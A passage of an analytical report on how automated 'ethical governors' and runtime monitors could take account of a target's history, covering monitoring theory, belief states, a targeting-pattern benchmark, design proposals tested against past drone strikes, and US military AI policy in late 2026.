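They require the added variables to be sufficient, meaning that the variables and the present state together determine whether the rule is satisfied. The variables must also be "dynamically closed", meaning that the software can always work out their next values from their current values and the state of the world. Two days and Shed clear are sufficient for the shed rule, since the verdict depends on nothing else, but they are not closed. When the man fires his mortar on Tuesday, software that stored only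 those two variables could not determine whether he had also fired it on Monday. First act and Earlier day let the software update Two days correctly.

In the 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that gives the smallest memory needed to apply a rule. Two histories are equivalent if the rule would treat them the same whatever later events were added to both. A finite memory is enough exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and the smallest memory has one state for each group.

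The shed rule has eight groups, because the man's record is at one of four stages (no hostile act, an act today, an act on an earlier day, or acts on two days) and at each stage the shed is either clear or not. Eight groups fit into three bits, so the four variables use one bit more than necessary. Bacchus and colleagues accept this in their variable-based method, which is simple to apply but does not always give the smallest memory.

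Other rules have infinitely many groups, such as one that bars an attack unless observers have seen a man armed on more days than unarmed. The difference between the two counts can grow without limit, and any two values of it can lead to different decisions after the same later observations, so no fixed amount of memory is enough. This matters little in practice, since a counter that goes up to a million takes only twenty bits.

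### Rules that a monitor can enforce

An ethical governor is an enforcement mechanism, meaning a monitor that can also block a step before it happens. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by mechanisms that only watch a system run and stop it before a forbidden step. One of his example rules forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read".

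Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A safety property forbids some bad event, and any violation occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone afterwards. The shed rule is a safety property because a violation would occur at the launch, and whether the launch violates the rule depends only on what has already happened.

Several other rules that a commander might want do not qualify. One is that soldiers must eventually collect the wounded. At no point have they broken this rule, because they could still arrive later. A deadline would make violations visible, but a monitor still could not prevent them, because it cannot stop time from passing. Another is that a man's religion must make no difference to the verdict. Checking this would require comparing his case with what would have happened to an otherwise identical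 man of another faith, but a monitor observes only one history.

A third requirement is that nobody be in the shed when the missile lands. That depends on the next thirty seconds, which the monitor has not yet observed. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's analysis by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A governor can block a launch, but it can only observe a boy walking towards the shed. If operators can steer the missile away in flight, the governor can control that action too, which would help with the duty to cancel an attack when the facts change.

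Designers can also enforce a stricter rule, as Schneider notes, because any system that obeys it also obeys the looser one. For example, they could bar the launch whenever anyone is within thirty seconds' walk of the shed. This would also prevent some lawful attacks, and in the extreme case a rule that forbids everything enforces every safety property.

Roşu proved that some safety properties are arbitrarily hard to monitor, but the hard ones are mathematical constructions, and rules in past-time logic are easy to monitor. Schneider saw no sign that the rules people want for real systems need much storage.

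### When observers are not sure

The monitor treats each event as certain. A real observer might be 95% sure that the man fired a mortar and 90% sure that he is the same man as on Monday. Kaelbling and colleagues represent this doubt with a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. After each action and observation, the software updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

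They illustrate it with a robot in a row of four squares. The robot recognises the third square, its goal, on arrival, but the other three look identical. It is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to move east, it goes east 90% of the time and west otherwise, staying put if there is no square in that direction. After two attempts to move east without reaching the goal, the probability that it is in the first square is 10%, the second 16% and the fourth 74%. A robot with no memory could not tell which of the three it was in.

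Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the software has it, no further detail of the past would improve its estimate of the present. A record of only the most probable state would not be sufficient, because it omits how uncertain the estimate is.

The shed rule shows why. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure of the Monday act, 95% sure of the Tuesday act, 90% sure that the track has stayed on one man, and 97% sure that the shed is clear. Software that rounds each of these to yes will treat the rule as satisfied, but if errors in the four judgements are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 79%.

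The guarantee also depends on the model. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the software has a complete and correct description of how the world changes and how likely each observation is in each state. If the description is wrong, the belief state will be wrong too, and the mistake may be impossible to undo. An analyst who counts fourteen visits to a tea house as fourteen independent pieces of evidence ends up 94% sure that a man is a fighter. If the analyst stores only the 94% and then learns that all regulars go every day, he can't work back to the correct 0.2%, because he no longer has a record of the visits.

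Belief states can also become very large. If each of forty people gathered in the open, as at Datta Khel, could be a fighter or a civilian, there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, and each needs its own probability. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller say that computing or even representing a full belief state is intractable for large problems, and they use an approximation that stays fairly close to it in many settings.

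Storing a separate probability for each of the forty people would not record how the estimates depend on one another. If the gathering is a council of elders, nearly all of the men are civilians, so evidence that one of them is an elder should change the estimate for everyone else.

### What a summary leaves out

On Wednesday an informant reports that the man who fired the mortar on Monday was the suspect's brother. The monitor's variable Two days is yes, but the monitor has not stored which two days. Without Monday's act, the rule is still satisfied if the suspect also fired on Wednesday morning, but not otherwise. The stored variables are the same in both cases, so the argument about identical images applies to the summary too, and no program that has only the four variables can make the correction properly.

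To stay accurate after any such correction, a summary would have to list every day on which observers recorded a hostile act. After thirty days there are about a billion possible lists, and the number doubles every day, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem no fixed amount of memory is enough. The list takes only one bit a day, but an analyst also needs to know which video, which track and whose judgement each entry rests on, in order to tell which entries the informant's news affects.

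The reliable remedy is to keep the raw records, correct them, and rerun the monitor from the start. Rerunning it is quick because the software reads each event once. Keeping the records and their links to the labels takes much more work. At Minab, the analyst who noticed the school recorded it, but in a tool that was not connected to the target database.

Designers also have to foresee which events matter. Schneider warns that the rule about files and messages works only if its designers have identified every way the program can send a message, including the obscure ones. For the shed, designers would have to think of the back door, a tunnel, and a baby carried in under a coat. They would also need to anticipate events that concern neither the shed nor the track, such as a ceasefire, an amnesty or the man's surrender to a local police post, none of which changes the four variables.

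This is a version of the frame problem in artificial intelligence. After any event, a reasoner has to work out which of its beliefs still hold, and nobody can list in advance everything each event changes or leaves alone. A monitor avoids the problem by assuming that a variable keeps its value until a listed event changes it.

The choice of operator affects how much harm this assumption does. A "once" condition stays true after it first becomes true. "Once a naval building" would have remained true of the Minab school forever, so a rule written that way inevitably produces stale records. A "since" condition can lapse, as in "(no sign of civilian use) since (seen in naval use)", but someone still has to observe the new fence and the separate entrance and report them to the monitor.

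Wrong labels add up in a "once" condition, much as they did for the farmer whom Arkin's governor reclassified every second. Requiring hostile acts on two days slows this but does not stop it. If the farmer is tracked without a break and has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly labelled each day, the chance of meeting the two-day condition is 26% after a hundred days and 88% after a year.

A time limit largely removes this effect. If the rule counts only acts in the last fourteen days, the chance that errors alone satisfy it on any given day is about 0.8%, however long the surveillance has lasted. The monitor has to store a date for each recent act. The time limit does not help with recurring errors, such as the software labelling a shovel as a rifle every morning.

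### Software that learns from event histories

When nobody can write the rule down, engineers train software to recognise a pattern from examples. The more past behaviour the software has to remember, the harder it is to train. For Sculley and colleagues' hypothetical fishing vessel, a two-day memory gives nine possible states, but a seven-day memory would give 2,187, far more than their hundred days of data could cover. Training software, like writing rules, therefore depends on finding a good summary of the past.

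In *TRACTA*, Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), of the University of Turin and Italy's School of Advanced Defense Studies, tested how much a summary helps. Their benchmark consists of 200 invented military operations, each with 96 events, such as cyber disruptions, strikes on ports and supply delays, over 96 time steps. Half of the operations contain a pattern of serious damage that no single event reveals. One such pattern occurs when several capabilities, such as port operations and fuel distribution, stay below set levels for at least four steps, and there have been at least four events against three different targets in the previous fourteen steps.

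The programs had three tasks. In the first, they saw eight steps and predicted whether a pattern would be present three, six or twelve steps later. In the second, they saw eight steps and judged whether a pattern was present at the end of them. In the third, they saw the whole operation and judged whether it contained a pattern. Three neural networks received only the raw events. A fourth network and a simplified set of hand-written rules received a running summary of the condition of twenty capabilities. At each step, a capability's level fell by a fifth, then changed to reflect new events and damage to related capabilities.

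Romei de Socio and colleagues scored the programs by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positive cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the positive and negative cases, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Hand-written rules | Best network with raw events | Network with running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a pattern 3 to 12 steps ahead | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.686 |
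| Detect a pattern now | 0.638 | 0.654 | 0.785 |
| Classify the whole operation | 0.593 | 0.755 | 0.787 |

The network with the summary did best on all three tasks, though none of the scores is high. Its lead was smallest when the other networks had access to the whole operation. This fits the theory, since a summary of the past should help most when a program has no direct access to that past.

But memory explains only part of the lead. The summary network also received the direct effect of each event on the twenty capabilities. When the researchers removed the running levels and kept only these effects, the score for detecting a pattern fell from 0.785 to 0.736, still well above 0.654. Translating events into their consequences seems to have mattered at least as much as remembering them. The comparison also favours the summary, because Romei de Socio and colleagues used the same capability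 levels to define the correct answers.

When the researchers shuffled the eight steps in each window in one test, the score for predicting a pattern fell only from 0.686 to 0.675. The network apparently responded mainly to what had happened recently and much less to the order in which it happened. A network that worked this way would have trouble telling apart the two histories of the shed, which differ only in order.

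A separate experiment showed that a program can score well without following events. When the researchers left in the real names of targets and places, a simple classifier scored 0.899 on whole operations, better than any of the networks in the main comparison, because it could use which names tended to appear in damaging operations. When they replaced the names with labels that changed from one operation to the next, its score fell to 0.562. Software trained on surveillance records could similarly learn which addresses appear in the files of known militants instead of what people do there.

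Some of the correct answers were also impossible to know in time, because whether a pattern counts as present at a given step depends partly on whether the damaged side recovers over the next six to eight steps. A program with only past data can only estimate the answer, and Schneider's result implies that a monitor could not enforce a rule defined this way.

Romei de Socio and colleagues are cautious about their results. The test set had only thirty operations, the margins of error overlap, and some test operations shared their timing with operations used in training. The recurrent networks they compared had between 120,000 and 131,000 parameters, far fewer than the language models that now work with Maven, so the scores are a poor guide to what the largest models can do. The events were also computer-generated records, so the software did not have to interpret video.

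## Proposals for putting history into automated checks

A monitor can apply a rule about the past with very little memory if the events it receives are accurate. Designers must decide who supplies those events, how long they stay valid and who may question them. The five designs below differ on these points. Arkin's prototype is an example of one, and the other four are mostly recommendations from inquiries and critics, or techniques that engineers have so far used for other purposes.

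### An outside system supplies the verdict

In Arkin's design, another system classifies someone as a fighter, and the governor checks other conditions, such as the location, nearby landmarks and expected civilian harm. Arkin noted in an essay for a United Nations collection (UNODA, 2017) that the governor also needs an obligation from a human commander. If the commander studied the target for weeks before writing the obligation, some history enters the check, but only in the form of the commander's approval.

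The design is easy to test because testers can feed the governor verdicts that they know to be right or wrong. Engineers can also improve the classifier without changing the legal rules. As with the prototype, however, the governor cannot correct a wrong verdict, and an officer may mistake its approval for independent confirmation of who the target is.

Designers could require each verdict to include its date, its sources and a probability, and have the governor refuse any verdict that rests on a single source. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That software would then have to pass the same reviews as the drone that acts on its verdicts.

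### The governor keeps its own event log

In this proposal, the governor receives events instead of a verdict, and a monitor tests a rule against them. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have built something similar for unmanned submarines. By Arkin's account, their software monitors a mission as it runs and detects breaches of its rules before they occur. In tests, it kept a vehicle out of forbidden areas while the vehicle completed its search. Its log covers the vehicle's own conduct, so a targeting version would also need a reliable record of someone else's.

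British researchers have used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, to check that a simulated aircraft's software picks the most ethical plan available. A similar proof could show that a monitor applies its rule correctly, but not that the log is accurate, for example that a man recorded as holding a rifle was not holding a shovel.

The main drawback is that the governor would block some lawful attacks. At the invented 98% success rate, if the software noticed every failed handover and reset the record, the governor would lose the history of nearly two in three real bomb-layers within fifty handovers. Armed forces would also have to keep detailed files on many civilians, because nobody can know in advance whose history will matter.

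### Every classification expires

Before the Minab strike, the targeting software displayed alerts that the data was old, and commanders bypassed them. An expiry rule would turn such an alert into a block. Each entry would carry a shelf life and the date of the last observation behind it. Once the shelf life had passed, the governor would bar the attack until someone had looked again. The shelf life might be minutes for a drone crew's belief about who is driving a car, and a day or two for a belief about who lives in a house.

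Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one military building in 200 passes to civilian use each year, and that a commander accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that an entry is out of date. Staff must then check each building every 73 days (0.001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.2 years). A list of 10,000 buildings needs 137 checks a day, which nine analysts can do if each check takes half an hour. The true rate is unknown and probably rises sharply in wartime, when families move into whatever building is empty.

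The rule would fail if staff could renew an entry by clicking on it, so the software should renew an entry only after a new observation. It should also require someone outside the operation to approve any exception. Neither precaution would correct an entry that was wrong from the start, even if it was recent.

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes something similar for the software itself. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend a targeting system in comparable missions while independent reviewers examined its data and the approval process. The government would also have to explain the system's role publicly. The idea comes from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service has failed too often.

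Such a rule works only after a first disaster, but it could keep the same outdated database from causing a second. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran, so a suspension after Minab would have disrupted the whole campaign from its first day. The rule would also give an enemy a reason to fake civilian deaths or to cause them.

### Someone looks for evidence against the target

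The "red team" that the air force's inspector general recommended after the Kabul strike is one version of this design. The challenger would start from the opposite assumption, that the driver of the white Corolla is an aid worker, and ask what the crew should expect to see that day and whether it has seen anything an aid worker would not do.

From 2022 the Pentagon had civilian-harm specialists in its regional commands doing related work. They tried to build a picture of life on the ground in combat zones, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Someone with that knowledge could have told the crew over Uruzgan who travels there before dawn in February.

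A program could do part of the search, such as comparing an address with school websites and charity registers. Hudson notes that the Minab school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. But a program trained on the same labels as the original classifier would tend to approve the same mistakes, just as informants who had seen the phone list added no evidence.

A challenger also raises doubts about correct targets. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed targets are mistakes, and the challenger blocks 12 of those 20 but also 12 of the 80 correct ones. The share of mistakes among the remaining attacks falls from 20% to about 11%, and the commander gives up or delays 12 lawful attacks. Whether the reduction in mistakes justifies this depends on what those 12 people would do next.

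### A person approves with the whole record and enough time

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranks weapons by how much a person decides. At the top of his scale, a person deliberates about the target before any attack, understands the current situation, and has time to think and a way to call the attack off. Further down, software proposes a target and a person approves it, or has only a short time to veto it.

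Hudson similarly argues that someone who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgement. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

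The Israeli and American militaries had enough people to review each target for much longer than 20 seconds, although trained analysts are scarcer than soldiers. Reviewing Lavender's 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, a hundred officers working eight-hour days would need about 46 days. American forces struck about 342 targets a day during the Iran war, and having two reviewers spend an hour on each would have required 86 people working eight-hour shifts. An hour is still too short to watch weeks of video.

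Delay is a more serious problem, because a man who is at home now may leave within the hour, and a commander who expects that will press the reviewer to hurry. Extra time also helps less if the reviewer already believes the case against him. The observers in Kabul had eight hours and still got it wrong.

### Testing the designs against five strikes

Every entry in this table is the author's inference from published accounts of the strikes. The event-log column assumes a rule that requires observed hostile acts before an attack on people. The table omits the Datta Khel strike because American officials never published the intelligence behind it.

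| Strike | Outside verdict | Event log | Expiry | Search for contrary evidence | Full human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan, 2010 | No. The crew's verdict was "enemy force" | Probably, unless the crew logged the convoy's turn as an attack | No. The information was hours old | Probably. Reports of children and the turn away were already available | Probably. The convoy was twelve miles from the soldiers, so there was time |
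| Shawal valley, 2015 | No. Officials were nearly certain that no civilians were there | Only if the rule barred attacks on any building nobody had seen empty | No. Surveillance was nearly continuous | Unlikely. Nobody had seen any trace of the hostages | No. Officials had hundreds of hours of video |
| Kabul, 2021 | No. The observers had identified a bomber | Possibly, unless they logged the containers as explosives | No. The car had been in view all day | Possibly. The police station visit was a clue, but the commander feared losing the car | Doubtful. A reviewer would have seen the same ambiguous day and the same warning |
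| Minab, 2026 | No. The file listed a naval facility | No. A log built from that file would have had the same error | Very probably, if nobody could bypass the block | Very probably. The school had a website and an analyst had noted the change | Probably, if the record included a recent image |
| Barisha, 2019 | No. The soldiers took the van for a threat | Unlikely. They took its approach as a hostile act | No. The detection was minutes old | No. There was no time | No. There was no time |

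An outside verdict would have failed in every case in the table because the people giving it were already convinced. Expiry would have prevented only the Minab strike, but it would not have needed a clever analyst, because any proper check after 2016 would have shown that the school was separate from the base.

The table makes some of the designs look better than they are. The search for contrary evidence looks strong partly because journalists have since found the evidence, and a red team working at the time would not have known which clue to trust. The table also leaves out lawful attacks that the designs would have blocked. According to General McKenzie, militants fired rockets from a white Corolla in Kabul the next morning, and a red team that doubted the evidence against every such car might have spared that one too.

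### Whether machines would judge better than soldiers

In his 2017 essay, Arkin argues that robots may one day apply the law of war better than people. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. Designers can also build it without "scenario fulfillment", the habit people have under stress of fitting new information to an existing story. Arkin gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Scenario fulfillment is believed to be part of the reason. He thought the technology was probably a decade or two away.

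The best reply is that much of the haste comes from commanders' schedules and has little to do with fear. The Predator crew over Uruzgan sat safely in Nevada and still convinced itself that it should attack. Officers using Lavender hurried because the software gave them more names than they could check. Software can also fit facts to a story. SKYNET's analysts trained it on phones whose travel patterns they already found interesting, and it then looked for similar patterns.

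Arkin claims that a robot can be free of the habit, but some robots could still have it. Researchers could test a particular system by giving it and a group of people the same surveillance record of a man, adding one fact that points to his innocence, and measuring how far each lowers the estimate that he is a fighter.

Sharkey objects to an earlier step in the process. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argues that sensors may distinguish a person from a car but cannot reliably distinguish a civilian from a fighter. Programmers also have no usable definition to encode, since Additional Protocol I describes a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Recognising a civilian takes common sense and some grasp of what people intend.

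Arkin's supporters can answer that people watching the same video have the same difficulty. Software would then need only to do better than a drone crew, and Uruzgan shows that this may not be a high standard. Trials in which the testers know who is a civilian and who is a fighter could measure how often the software and the crews are wrong, and DARPA's ASIMOV programme is trying to develop tests of roughly this kind. But a simulated village contains only the kinds of civilian its designers thought to include, and the errors at Uruzgan and Datta Khel came from customs that the observers had not considered.

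Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, doubts that more data would help. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she distinguishes how accurately a weapon hits what its operators aim at from how accurately they judge it to be a target. People interpret sensor data through categories such as "military-age male", and collecting more data does not show that the categories are right.

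An army could answer that it can check its categories against the facts on the ground, as Azmat Khan did when she visited strike sites in Iraq and Syria. Her result supports Suchman, since the Pentagon's reviewers, using the original data, had missed most of the misidentifications. It also suggests that investigators could estimate how often the categories fail by visiting a random sample of strike sites, at least where they can safely go.

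In *A Theory of the Drone*, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou objects to pattern-of-life analysis itself. Geographical Imaginations' *Under American Skies* summarises his argument that the method looks for departures from normal routine and treats them as signs of a threat, so ordinary life becomes grounds for suspicion. It also mistakes the form of an activity for its substance, and adding data on phone contacts often makes the mistake worse.

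Chamayou takes the point about phones from the journalist Gareth Porter. Analysts who map a network count calls and visits but not the reasons for them. Civilians who call a number on the list therefore appear on the chart as part of the insurgency, and those with several such links are likely to be added to the list. In September 2010 an air strike in Takhar, in northern Afghanistan, hit an election convoy after this kind of analysis. A man who lost five relatives in the strike went to court in London over a British agency's alleged part in compiling the list.

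The strongest reply is that a signature can describe a hostile act, such as handling explosives, instead of unusual behaviour. Routine can also protect people, as the children's routine at Minab would have if anyone had watched the school.

An intelligence agency could find out how often unusual behaviour has an innocent explanation by following up a random sample of the people its software flags, without attacking them, and it could publish the result. Whether a government should be allowed to watch millions of people to find a few thousand fighters is a political question that this error rate would not settle.

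### Safeguards at the end of 2026

The Pentagon's main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is meant to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any decision to use force with them. It does not specify how long a person must take or what records they must see. An official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

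Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from a similar group before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Little about how the review works is public. A spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that another official said in August 2023 that the revised process had begun but that he could not give details.

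The directive governs weapons, so it largely excludes software that only rates people or proposes targets for someone to approve. Yet most interpretation of a target's history happens in that software. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would narrow the gap, Hudson writes, by extending the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommend attacks. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that in the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

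The administration wants to move faster. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for AI and gives outside regulators no role. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter (Gallego, 2026) that a hurried rewrite could put American and allied forces at risk, and asked what would offset any cut in testing or in operators' ability to use their judgement. The Pentagon also now requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so a company's own limits are no longer much of a safeguard.

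#### The civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, it called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack. In effect, it applied pattern-of-life analysis to civilians in order to protect them.

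Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the heads of the military's major commands whether to cut staff by 65%, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Rose and Allam found that nine chose the 65% cut because it preserved most of the work, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists. A year before the command's forces struck the school in Minab, its leaders warned in a memo that cuts would make American forces less efficient and raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

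Hegseth made the cuts anyway, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised the commands, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records while it developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Losing the database matters for automated checks because engineers would need records of past mistakes to learn how often a classification fails.

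Members of Congress have said that the cuts may break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By late August the Pentagon was considering partly reversing them. That month it acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting deaths from the boat strikes (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*).

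#### Israel, the allies and a new command

The Israeli army says an analyst independently checks each target, but its public response to the Lavender reports gave no minimum time for that check. Britain's 2022 defence policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which leaves commanders to decide how much a reviewer must see. In September 2026 a multinational group met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States, which had helped found the group, sent no delegation, according to Allam and Rose (2026), *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

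The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets 1 October 2027 as its start date. The mission statement in the memo covers building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, but not how they will verify their targets. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.
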